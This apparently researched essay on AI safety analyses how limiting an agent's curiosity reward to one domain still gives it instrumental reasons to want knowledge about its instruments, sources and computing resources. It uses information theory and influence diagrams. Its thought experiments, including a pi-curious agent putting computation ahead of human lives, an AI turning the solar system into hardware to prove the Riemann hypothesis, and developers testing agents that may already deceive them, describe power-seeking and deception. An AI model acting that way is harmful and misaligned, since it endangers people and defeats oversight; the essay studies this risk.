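# How curiosity limited to one domain creates a demand for general knowledge in AI agents

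## Curiosity drives and the idea of limiting them to one domain

Artificial curiosity is a machine learning technique in which designers reward a program for learning something new or encountering something it did not expect. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Most curiosity rewards are general, so any novelty is rewarded. A designer could also write a narrow one that rewards only learning about, say, the chemistry of solar cells. But learning chemistry depends on instruments, other people's data, and laboratories that somebody runs, and an agent that understood this would still have a use for knowing about them.

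### Rewards, values and wants

Such an agent has parts that are easy to confuse. The reward function is the rule that scores what happens to the agent and drives its learning; designers write it, or, in animals, evolution did. The world model is the agent's learned picture of how things work, which it uses to predict and plan. The value function is its learned estimate of how much reward a situation or a plan will lead to. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, give the usual definition. The value of a situation s is

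v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

the expected sum of the rewards R that follow, with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward in the series counts for about 39 per cent of its face value.

The agent has to learn these values by correcting its estimates. After each step, it adds the reward it received to the discounted estimate for the situation it has reached. It then moves its old estimate for the situation it just left part of the way towards that total. Value therefore spreads backwards from rewarding situations to the ones that come before them. Ady and colleagues describe a rat in a box where a lever yields chocolate only while a light is on. A rat that has learned this benefits from watching for the light, even though the light itself provides no food.

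Here, an agent "wants" something if its value function gives high scores to plans that lead to it. A want is terminal if the agent wants the thing for its own sake, and instrumental if it wants the thing as a means to something else. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates the difference in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, part of a series he first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. One person wants to stay alive because life is wonderful. Another is old, sick and exhausted, but refuses to die before finishing a novel. Both will look after their health for now, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart until the novel is finished.

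### A brain in two parts

Byrnes writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns and plans on the same principles as the human brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into two subsystems by whether they learn from scratch. The Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, starts life with useless, random outputs and becomes competent through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the reward function and other things the genome specifies in advance, such as goosebumps in the cold, hunger and fear at the edge of a precipice. On this account, squirrels and people have broadly similar learning machinery, and they end up so different partly because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's rewards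 social status, among other things.

In a brain-like AGI, programmers' code would take the place of the genome, and a curiosity drive would be one term in that code's reward function. It would reward the agent for learning or for encountering something unexpected. Byrnes notes that this kind of reward is unusual. Most reward functions depend on what happens outside the agent, such as winning a game or balancing a pole, whereas a curiosity reward depends on what happens in the agent's own model.

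Limiting a curiosity drive to one domain is difficult because the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts. The genome cannot wire a reward to the neurons that will one day represent debt or soy sauce, because nobody knows in advance which neurons those will be. "Learning about solar cells" is also a learned concept, so the programmers would need fixed code that can recognise it inside a model the agent builds for itself. Even if they managed this, they would still face the harder problem of what happens once the agent has the narrowed drive.

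### Surprise, information gain and knowledge-seeking agents

Researchers have written many curiosity rewards, and most of them measure something in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The general measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin gives one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives 0.47 bits, because a sensible guess is usually right, and a two-headed coin gives none. The quantity −log₂ p for a single outcome is the surprise at that outcome, so entropy is average surprise.

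The simplest curiosity reward pays for surprise itself, or prediction error:

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action).

A curious agent receives more reward when its model gave a low probability to what then happened. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Deepak Pathak and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used version. Its agent predicts a compressed description of the next screen rather than every pixel. The agent learns this description by working out which action led from one screen to the next, so the description keeps only what helps with that task. Even this supposedly general curiosity therefore depends on a choice about what the agent should be curious about.

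Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no reward for points. Agents using Pathak's kind of description collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. They also learned to avoid dying, although they got no reward for survival and the experimenters had removed the signal that marks the end of a game. Death sent the agent back to the opening screen, which it could already predict, so it could earn little reward there. Avoiding death was an instrumental want that arose in a very simple system rewarded only for surprise.

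However, surprise is a poor measure of learning when the world contains real randomness. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. It expects heads with probability ¾, so its average surprise at the first toss is 0.81 bits. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows that the coin is fair. It has nothing more to learn about the coin, but each further toss still brings a full bit of surprise. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in a virtual maze with a television that the agent could control. The agent could reward itself by using the television to produce randomness, without making progress through the maze.

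Information gain avoids this. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about something, and as a reward it reads

r = H(Θ | history) − H(Θ | history, new observation),

where Θ stands for whatever the agent is unsure of and H now measures the uncertainty that remains given what it has seen. In the coin example Θ is the kind of coin, which starts at one bit of uncertainty. Tails removes all of it. Heads leaves the agent two-thirds confident in a two-headed coin, with 0.92 bits still to resolve. The expected gain from the first toss is 0.31 bits, and the other half bit of surprise was pure chance. Once the agent knows that the coin is fair, further tosses earn nothing.

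*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with introducing the measure in 1956. In *VIME* (2016), Houthooft, Chen and colleagues made it practical for neural networks by approximating the agent's beliefs about how its surroundings respond to its actions. They multiplied the gain by a number η, which sets how strong the urge to explore should be, and added the result to the ordinary reward.

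Theorists have asked what an agent would be like if it had no other reward at all. Laurent Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, defined one whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Ordinary agents must divide their time between exploring and cashing in on what they know; for this one, exploring is cashing in. The 2011 version worked only in worlds without chance. As Orseau admitted in an interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), it might otherwise stare at a detuned television forever. The repair came from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, whose agent does not count noise as information. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, writes its reward as

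u = Ent(w before) − Ent(w after),

where Ent is entropy again and w is the agent's spread of belief over every hypothesis about the world that it entertains. When he ran small approximations of both designs in a grid world with a source of noise, the surprise-seekers got stuck on the noise while the information-seeker went on exploring. These agents are idealisations. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, showed that a program can approach a near-optimal policy in the limit, through provisional answers that eventually come right, but it cannot tell when they have. The idealisation is still useful here, because it is curiosity without any limit of subject. Orseau and colleagues also proved that their agent avoids inescapable traps, so the Atari agents' caution about dying has a counterpart in the theory.

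Rewarding curiosity can fail to produce the most learning even when the curiosity isn't limited to one domain. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses whether to inspect the machine. Inspecting it reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but turns off a changing display of random digits and colours. An agent that maximises surprise always keeps the display, however patient it is. Some rewards for changes in belief can also favour getting less information in instalments over getting all of it at once. The behaviour a curiosity reward produces therefore depends on its exact form and can't be inferred from its name alone.

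### Why have the drive, and why switch it off

Byrnes thinks that a general agent will probably need a curiosity drive early in training. An agent that knows nothing about the world or itself cannot see that information is useful, so something must push it to seek information before it has its own reasons to. He bases this on the record of machine learning and the apparent presence of such a drive in people, but he puts a question mark beside it in his table of what a general intelligence requires. The Atari results show that curiosity is useful, but not that it is necessary. Burda and colleagues suspected that curiosity succeeded partly because game designers lay out worlds in which novelty leads to progress, and in a few games the curious agent did worse than a random one. Byrnes's argument is about brain-like AGI, and he thinks present-day language models owe their abilities overwhelmingly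 to imitating human text.

The same drive is dangerous in a capable agent, because satisfying its curiosity competes with everything else people care about. In his example, an agent that is curious enough about the digits of π might put computing more of them ahead of human lives. It would do so without malice, because its reward contains a term for learning and no term, or too small a term, for whatever the learning uses up.

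Byrnes's remedy is to turn the curiosity drive off once the agent is intelligent enough. An agent that understands the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information anyway, because it has learned from experience that this helps it invent things. He expects that removing the drive at that point would even improve the agent's performance. But he cannot say when that point is. Developers might have to find it by trial and error on agents that could already be deceiving them, which he calls "a gnarly problem".

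Turning off the curiosity drive stops the agent from wanting knowledge for its own sake, but the agent still wants knowledge as a means to its other goals. It therefore still behaves as though it were curious, which matters when curiosity is limited to one domain.

### One subject, or one question

Limiting the drive to one domain looks like a way to keep its benefits without having to guess when to turn it off. If the agent is curious only about solar cells, the designers can leave the drive on, and the agent has no terminal reason to investigate its programmers or the company's finances. A limit would also give the drive a direction, which Byrnes points out a bare curiosity drive lacks. Without one, an agent might study the patterns in clouds forever, or those of Rule 110, a simple computational process that keeps generating intricate patterns, and ignore people and technology altogether.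 Human newborns seem to be innately drawn to faces and speech, so some steering may have been necessary in human evolution too.

Psychologists have long distinguished two kinds of curiosity. Diversive curiosity is the search for any stimulation, for example to relieve boredom, while specific curiosity is the desire for a particular piece of information. Ady and colleagues, who argue that machines should have more specific curiosity, observe that existing curiosity rewards favor any kind of novelty. Specific curiosity has two properties that a safety-minded designer would like. It is directed, in that the curious person plans how to find the answer, and it ends when satisfied. Someone who has learned how the hero escaped does not keep rereading the page, whereas a hungry rat will keep pressing the same lever. Ady and colleagues admit that there is little direct evidence that curiosity ends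 this way, though in one experiment people who had seen only a blurred picture reported more curiosity than people who had then also seen the clear version.

It is easy to write a reward of this kind down. Take the formula for information gain and replace Θ, which could be anything about the world, with a single target question Z:

r = H(Z | history) − H(Z | history, new observation).

The agent earns reward, measured in bits, only for learning about Z. If the domain is a whole subject, Z is a large collection of questions, and the agent may never run out of them.

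This formula limits the reward, which the designers control. It does not specify what the agent seeks, which depends on the value function and on planning, so an agent can seek something other than what it is rewarded for. In an experiment that Ady and colleagues recount, researchers put up a placard beside a lift with a trivia question and a note that the answer was in the nearby stairwell. More people took the stairs, because they were curious about the answer rather than the stairs. An agent can also seek a fact, just as it can seek a place, if knowing that fact would help it choose its next step. Decision theorists call the worth of such a fact the value of information.

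The agent can also learn things it never went looking for. In Byrnes's picture, the cortex builds a predictive model of whatever comes in through the senses. An agent that reads ten thousand chemistry papers will learn a fair amount about who writes them, who funds the work and which laboratories have had to retract results, whether or not its reward function rewards learning any of that.

Ady and colleagues give the example of a detective story reader who wonders how a dark splash came to be on a restaurant wall. A waiter explains that two clergymen threw soup at it, and this satisfies the reader's curiosity, they add, provided the reader trusts the waiter. To settle the question about the stain, the reader must therefore partly settle whether the waiter is reliable. The example raises the question of whether designers who limit what the reward function rewards also limit what the agent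 seeks and comes to know.

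## How a reward for one answer gives value to other knowledge

An agent with a restricted curiosity reward depends on its sources, as the detective story reader depends on the waiter. Its reward formula is simple enough for us to calculate the value to the agent of a fact about such a source.

### Payments that add up

Write Hₜ for the agent's uncertainty about the target question Z after t observations. The restricted reward for each step is then

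rₜ = Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ.

Without discounting, the payments over n steps come to

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = (H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ.

The intermediate terms cancel, so an agent that starts with no idea whether Z is 0 or 1 and ends up certain collects one unit in total. The total is the same whether the agent made one decisive measurement, a hundred weak ones, or one it could interpret only after studying the maintenance records for a month. A discount makes an early answer worth more than a late one, so the agent will hurry, but the formula still has no term for the subjects it studies along the way.

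Some rewards can be negative. If an agent is 90 per cent sure that Z is 1 and new evidence returns it to 50 per cent, its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, and it loses 0.53 units of reward even though it has learned something. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the mathematics of choosing experiments, states the general rule: an observation reduces entropy on average, but not for every possible result. Many designs avoid negative rewards by rewarding the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which measures how far the agent's new beliefs have moved from its old ones and is never negative. The expected reward for an observation is the same either way.

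The divergence rewards cancel neatly only on average, because on a single run an agent whose opinion swings back and forth is rewarded for each swing. *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Dong and Huan, 2023) proved that rewarding each step gives the same expected total as a single reward at the end, whatever policy the agent follows. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) extended the result to agents that choose when to stop.

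The total reward is also capped, because an agent cannot lose more uncertainty than it started with. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses this limit for an agent that explores by handing control to a human mentor. The agent's chance of exploring depends on how much information it expects to gain, and those gains cannot add up to more than the entropy of its initial beliefs, so that chance must fall toward zero. Likewise, answering a one-bit question can earn at most one unit of reward, which is an advantage of restricting the reward. But the cap does not limit how much the agent may have to learn to earn that unit.

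### Parameters of interest and nuisance parameters

Statisticians who design experiments have long worked with objectives of this kind. They divide a model's unknown quantities into parameters of interest, which the experiment is meant to estimate, and nuisance parameters, which also affect the data but are not of interest themselves. Feng and Marzouk (2019), in *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design*, give the example of a chemical experiment whose outcome depends on many reaction rates, only a few of which matter to the chemist. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) describes the aim as finding observations that are informative about the parameter of interest "regardless of the auxiliary parameter".

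The target can also be a quantity that a model predicts. Shen and colleagues point out that temperature and pressure readings help to fit a weather model, but the person paying for them may only want to know whether it will rain. They built a reinforcement learning agent for such cases. Its reward has three weights, for information about which model is right, about the model's parameters, and about a quantity the model predicts. Setting the last weight to 1 and the others to 0 implements curiosity limited to one domain. Even then, the agent's formal state has to be its joint belief about the models, their parameters, the predicted quantity and the nuisance parameters.

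Narrowing the reward does change what such an agent does. Feng and Marzouk show this with a small example that one can solve by hand. There are two unknown numbers, θ and η, and the experimenter has a dial d that runs from 0 to 1. The experiment returns two readings,

y₁ = dθ + noise and y₂ = (1 − d)η + noise,

so turning the dial up gives a clearer view of θ and a dimmer one of η. If both unknowns start with a standard normal distribution and the noise has standard deviation σ, the expected gain about θ is

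½ log₂(1 + d²/σ²),

and the gain about η is the same expression with 1 − d in place of d. Take σ = 0.1. An experimenter who wants only θ sets the dial to 1, and gains 3.33 bits about θ and nothing about η. One who wants both does best with the dial at ½, which gives 2.35 bits about each and 4.70 in all. (With much noisier readings, splitting the effort stops being worthwhile, and the second experimenter too should concentrate on one unknown.)

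*Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of objective on a more realistic problem, which *Optimal experimental design* also describes. A source somewhere in a square releases a substance that spreads and drifts towards the top right corner, and the experimenter can place one sensor. The best sensor positions for locating the source are about a fifth of the square's side length from its centre. The best position for predicting the later concentration at a particular spot is quite different.

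So far this is what a designer of restricted curiosity would hope to see. In Feng and Marzouk's example the agent that cares only about θ drops η completely. But it can do so only because each unknown has a reading to itself. Suppose that there is just one reading, and that it mixes the two:

y = θ + η + noise.

This would happen if η were the unknown offset of a badly zeroed scale. With the same distributions and noise as before, the reading now gives only 0.50 bits about θ. If the agent also knows η, it can subtract the offset, and the reading gives 3.33 bits. Knowing η is now worth 2.83 bits to the agent, even though its reward is the same, because the relationship between η and the evidence about θ has changed.

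Even an agent that cannot measure η must account for it. To predict what an experiment will reveal about θ, the agent must average over all possible values of η. *Optimal experimental design* notes that this requires one extra integration, which makes the narrow objective harder to compute than the broad one.

### The faulty instrument

The same effect appears in a case with only three bits. Let Z be equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent cannot see Z, but it has an instrument that displays a reading Y. With probability q, the instrument has a fault, B, that makes it show the opposite of Z. The fault is independent of Z.

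When q = 0.5, the reading alone gives an agent 0 bits of information about Z, because the display is equally likely to show 0 or 1 whatever Z is. Knowledge of the fault alone also gives 0 bits, because whether the instrument is broken is no evidence about Z. An agent that has both knows Z for certain, which is 1 bit of information.

Now let q = 0.1, a more ordinary instrument, and suppose it shows 1. Either Z is 1 and the instrument is sound, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or Z is 0 and the instrument is faulty, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The odds are nine to one that Z is 1, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the agent has received a reward of 0.531 for taking the reading. If the agent then inspects the instrument, it learns Z for certain, because Z is 1 if the instrument is sound and 0 if it is faulty. The inspection therefore earns the remaining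 0.469 whatever it finds. At one unit of reward per bit, the agent would give up as much as 0.469 units of reward to learn about its instrument.

| Bits gained about Z | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From knowing about the fault alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the reading alone | 0 | 0.531 | 0.919 |
| From the fault, once the agent has the reading | 1 | 0.469 | 0.081 |
| From both together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

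The value of the inspection depends on how unsure the agent is about whether the instrument is right. An instrument that is wrong nine times in ten is as useful as one that is right nine times in ten, because the agent can reverse its reading, and the inspection is worth 0.469 bits in both cases. The inspection is worth most when the agent thinks the instrument is equally likely to be right or wrong. Once the agent has seen the display, finding out whether the instrument is sound also tells it whether Z is 1, so every bit it learns about the instrument is a bit about Z.

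The agent can also inspect first. It then gets no reward for the inspection and a full unit for the reading, and because the rewards add up, the total is the same as when it reads first. With a discount of 0.9 per step, reading first is worth 0.953 and inspecting first 0.9, so the agent slightly prefers to read first, but both plans include the inspection. An agent that learns by trial and error can come to value an unrewarded inspection, as the rat came to value watching for the light, because it leads to a situation in which reading brings a high reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead would have no reason to inspect first.

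The demand extends beyond the instrument. Suppose the agent cannot inspect the instrument directly and has to rely on a diagnostic program that is itself wrong one time in ten. After a reading from the q = 0.1 instrument, the program's verdict is worth 0.211 bits. Finding out whether that verdict is correct would be worth the remaining 0.258 bits. The agent now has a use for facts about the diagnostic program, even though the program never interacted with Z.

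However, 0.469 is only the most that knowing about the fault can be worth to the agent. If the agent gets a second instrument that it knows is sound, the second reading settles Z. Knowing about the first instrument's fault is then worth nothing, because it was valuable only for determining Z.

### The value of information

The 0.469 is a value of information, a quantity that Ronald Howard defined in 1966 in a paper whose main example was a company bidding for a building contract and wondering what it should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, state the definition in this way. Work out the best result that the agent can expect if it sees the fact X before deciding. Then work out the best result it can expect if it does not. The value of X is the difference:

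value of X = max E[U], with X observed − max E[U], with X unobserved,

where U is the agent's utility, the quantity it is trying to maximise, and each maximum runs over all the policies open to the agent. For an ideal agent the value is never negative, because it can always ignore what it has seen. It is zero if no possible value of X would lead the agent to decide differently.

A curiosity reward can be treated as involving a decision of that sort, even though the agent is rewarded for knowing something and not for using the knowledge. *Optimal experimental design* recounts that in 1979 the statistician José Bernardo treated inference as the choice of a probability distribution to announce, which is then scored against the truth. He wanted a score that rewards honest announcements and depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what turned out to be true. These requirements lead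 to the logarithm of that probability.

In the faulty-instrument example with q = 0.1, an agent that has seen nothing announces a probability of ½ and scores log₂ ½ = −1. If it sees the reading, it scores −0.469 on average, and if it also knows whether the instrument was faulty, it scores 0. The reading therefore adds 0.531 to the average score and knowing about the fault adds another 0.469, the same values as before. The restricted curiosity reward is therefore the value of information for an agent whose only decision is what probability to announce for Z.

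An agent that earns its reward in bits has a use for anything that would shift its confidence, including facts that an agent with a practical task could safely skip. Suppose the agent already gives Z = 1 a probability of 95 per cent before it looks at the q = 0.1 instrument. If it were rewarded for guessing Z correctly, the reading would be worthless, because even a reading of 0 would leave Z = 1 the better guess, at 68 per cent. An agent rewarded in bits expects to earn 0.115 units from the same reading.

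### Reading relevance off a graph

These calculations need a value for q, which designers will usually lack for the things a capable agent might investigate. They may still know what depends on what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of knowledge to identify which facts could have value for an agent.

They draw the situation as an influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes stand for facts about the world, one for the agent's decision, and one or more for its utility. An arrow from one fact to another means that the second depends on the first. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent observes the fact before it decides. For the faulty instrument, arrows run from Z and B to the reading Y because both affect it. Another arrow runs from Y to the decision D, the probability that the agent announces. Arrows from Z and D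 to the utility U show that the score depends on the truth and the announcement.

Two facts can carry information about each other only if an open path joins them. A path may follow arrows in either direction. Whether the path is open depends on the nodes between the two facts and on what the agent has observed.

If the arrows run straight through a node M (A → M → C), or out of it on both sides (A ← M → C), the path is open until the agent observes M. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first pattern with an imaginary university that predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attended, and the school affects the quality of the education, which affects the grade. Knowing a student's race doesn't improve the prediction if the predictor can already observe the school, but it does if the designers hide the school.

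If both arrows point into the node (A → M ← C), the node is a collider, and the path is closed until the agent observes M. In the faulty instrument, the display, Y, is a collider. The fault and the target are unrelated until the agent looks at the display. After that, each is evidence about the other.

Two nodes are d-separated when every path between them is closed. To test whether a fact X that does not depend on the decision D can have value for the agent, we add an arrow from X to D, as though the agent could observe X. X can have value if and only if it is not d-separated from the utility that D affects, given D and everything else the agent observes.

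The fault is connected to U by the path B → Y ← Z → U. When the agent does not observe Y, the collider closes this path, and knowing about the fault has no value, whatever q is. Observing the reading Y opens the path and makes the fault relevant. A designer who gives the agent data about Z therefore also gives it a reason to care about everything else that affected those data.

Keeping the agent away from the raw reading would not help, because a collider also opens when the agent observes something further downstream of it, such as a published paper that reports the reading or a database that includes it. More data can either increase or reduce the demand for other knowledge. The predictor no longer had a use for race once it was shown the high school, but the agent gained a use for information about the fault when it was shown a reading.

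Earlier researchers had proved that a d-separated fact never has value. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of the converse for a single decision, which is that if a fact is not d-separated, one can choose numbers for the graph that give it value. No test that uses the graph alone can therefore be sharper. But the converse guarantees only that some numbers give the fact value. The graph of the faulty instrument is the same for every q, yet learning about the fault is worth a full bit at q = 0.5, about a hundredth of a bit at q = 0.001, and nothing at q = 0, where there is no fault to learn about. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and that diagrams of this kind are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

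Their proof contains the faulty instrument in another form. It uses variables that are +1 or −1 with equal chance, joined through colliders that reveal only whether two neighbouring signs match. Each comparison is a reading with q = 0.5. It is worthless alone, but once the agent knows one of the two signs, it can work out the other. The proof allows a chain of any number of these comparisons. The agent sees the sign at one end and must state the sign at the other, which requires multiplying the first sign by the result of every comparison, so if one comparison is missing, the others are worth nothing.

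The cap on the agent's reward does not limit how much it needs to know. A chain of a hundred comparisons ends in a single bit, for which the agent receives at most one unit of reward, but the agent needs a hundred outside facts to work it out. Everitt and colleagues built the chain to prove a theorem, so it doesn't show how often real questions have this structure.

### More than one decision

A curious agent chooses a series of observations before it reaches a conclusion, and one observation can be valuable because it helps the agent decide whether to make another. The agent can therefore become interested in its equipment mainly when a reading contradicts what it believes. The earlier agent, which was 95 per cent sure that Z is 1, behaves this way if an inspection reduces its reward by 0.3 units. If the q = 0.1 instrument shows 1, only 0.05 bits of doubt remain, and the agent doesn't inspect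 the instrument. If the instrument shows 0, the agent has 0.91 bits of doubt and considers the instrument more likely to be faulty than sound, so it makes the inspection.

The proof for single decisions does not carry over directly to several decisions. Suppose the agent gets a point for a correct answer. If a later decision can also see X, it can earn the point without help, so seeing X has no value for the first decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues solved this by giving the later decision its own task. It has to report one digit of a random string and that digit's position, and the earlier decision controls which position it sees. The reported position then reveals whether the earlier decision knew X.

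They used this construction to prove a version of the criterion for several decisions. Applying it means removing every observation arrow that carries nothing useful for its decision, one arrow at a time, and checking the graph again after each removal, because removing one arrow can make another useless. A fact can have value for a decision if and only if its arrow remains.

The theorem covers soluble graphs, in which the agent can pick its best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. This is true of any agent that remembers all its past observations and actions. The theorem leaves out the value of remembering one's own past decisions, because an agent that settled on a plan in advance may not need to look up what it did. No such theorem has been proved yet for agents that forget important observations. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information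 in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) proved that some of the conditions in a proposed criterion are necessary and discussed the obstacles to proving the rest.

### What the demand depends on

The argument requires an agent that plans, or one whose learned values serve the same purpose as planning. An agent that already has a reading needs very little planning, because the inspection is rewarded immediately. Calibrating an instrument before using it, or learning a language to read a paper, takes more foresight.

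The agent's world model must also contain the dependency. Suppose two agents have the same q = 0.1 instrument. The first agent's model treats the errors as random, occurring one time in ten. The second has worked out that they come from a fault that is either present or absent. Before any inspection, both expect the same readings and draw the same conclusions from them. But the first believes that nobody could get more than 0.531 bits from the instrument, while the second knows that checking for the fault would provide the other 0.469. As an agent's understanding improves, it finds causes for more of what it used to treat as noise, and knowing about those causes becomes useful to it. Instrumental spillover should therefore grow with capability even if the reward function never changes.

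Finally, the knowledge must be worth more to the agent than it costs to get. Cheng and Huan subtract the cost of each experiment from the information it brings, and prove that the agent should stop exactly when stopping is worth at least as much as the expected value of continuing. With q = 0.1, the agent will inspect if the inspection costs 0.3 units, but if it costs 0.5, the agent will stop at 90 per cent certainty. A designer could raise this cost by penalising outside knowledge.

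The comparison has to include all future steps. Let q be 0.5 again, and suppose a reading subtracts 0.2 units from the agent's total and an inspection subtracts 0.3. Neither is worth doing alone at the start, because neither reveals anything about Z by itself. Together they add 1 unit and subtract 0.5. An agent that considered only the next step would never begin. Cheng and Huan criticise the usual stopping rules, which compare progress so far with a fixed threshold, for being short-sighted in this way.

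Cheng and Huan also found that trained agents can have the same problem. An agent that simultaneously learns what to measure and when to stop may start by stopping early. It then never discovers what it would have gained from later experiments, so it keeps stopping early. They avoided this by forcing their agents to continue at the beginning of training and only gradually letting them choose when to stop. Without such help, an agent might show no interest in its instrument because it never continued long enough to learn that inspecting it increases its reward.

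## How much outside knowledge a question calls for: instruments, computing power and methods

An agent that is curious about chemistry has an obvious use for knowledge of instruments, because chemists need them. Pure mathematics seems to need no such outside knowledge. The digits of π follow from its definition, and no fact about factories or power stations could change them, so a question about those digits seems the most likely kind to let an agent ignore the rest of the world.

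### Digits of π and the Riemann hypothesis

Two thought experiments suggest otherwise. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes's agent is curious about the digits of π and covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more of them. The other involves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, and humanity dies in the process. The page says the idea "possibly" comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

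Both machines need hardware only to resolve mathematical uncertainty. The formula for information gain describes an agent that instantly sees every consequence of what it knows. Such an agent would know every digit of π from the definition and have nothing to be curious about. A real agent can only guess a digit until it does the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has worked them out. If a digit of π is too distant to compute and there is no known pattern, the algorithm gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10 per cent. Calculating the digit then resolves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of uncertainty. The agent gains as much from the trillionth digit as from the hundredth, and there are always more digits to calculate.

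Calculations run on machines that use power and need space to store intermediate results. In 2022 Emma Haruka Iwao of Google computed 100 trillion digits of π in about 158 days. The calculation needed hundreds of terabytes of storage, and its speed depended largely on how fast data could move to and from the disks. An agent that wanted to compute more digits would benefit from knowing about disks, networks and electricity prices.

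The computer is also an instrument, and it can be faulty. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes such as 11 and 13) when a new computer gave a different result from his older ones. He spent months ruling out errors in his program and in other parts of the machine before he traced the problem to the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor. To answer a question about prime numbers, he had to find a hardware flaw that Intel had not told its customers about.

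A better method can replace a great deal of hardware. In November 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), writing on a social network for mathematicians, quoted a project that had verified the Riemann hypothesis for every zero up to a height of 100 million. The verification used Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and took more than 240,000 CPU hours on a supercomputer, or about 27 years on a single processor. A week after the post, a mathematician released a proof that covers every zero. An agent that knew only how to verify zeros up to a given height could never settle the hypothesis, however many supercomputers it used, unless it found a counterexample, because there are infinitely many zeros.

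### What the proof shows about the thought experiment

The mathematician was Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's Claude model. He released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct.

The question of whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true called for a great deal of knowledge beyond the zeta function. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's remark that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need. The argument descends from one that Stepanov used for function fields, where mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis. It also uses Fourier analysis and tools from the theory of automorphic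 forms. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. An agent rewarded only for learning whether the hypothesis is true would have had a use for all of this mathematics.

The proof refutes the idea that a question this hard must take a planet's worth of computers, but it is weak evidence about the rest of Minsky's story. Claude was working with an expert, and the result seems to have required the expert's guidance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. People decided how much computing power to provide, and Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, points out that Alpöge has not disclosed the amount. Minsky's machine is dangerous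 because it is free to take whatever would improve its chances. If a machine succeeds with what its owners give it, we don't learn what it would have done had it failed.

An earlier failure is slightly more informative. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a better lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Minsky's machine would have sought more hardware at this point. But Claude does not have that machine's single goal, so its behaviour is weak evidence about a machine that does.

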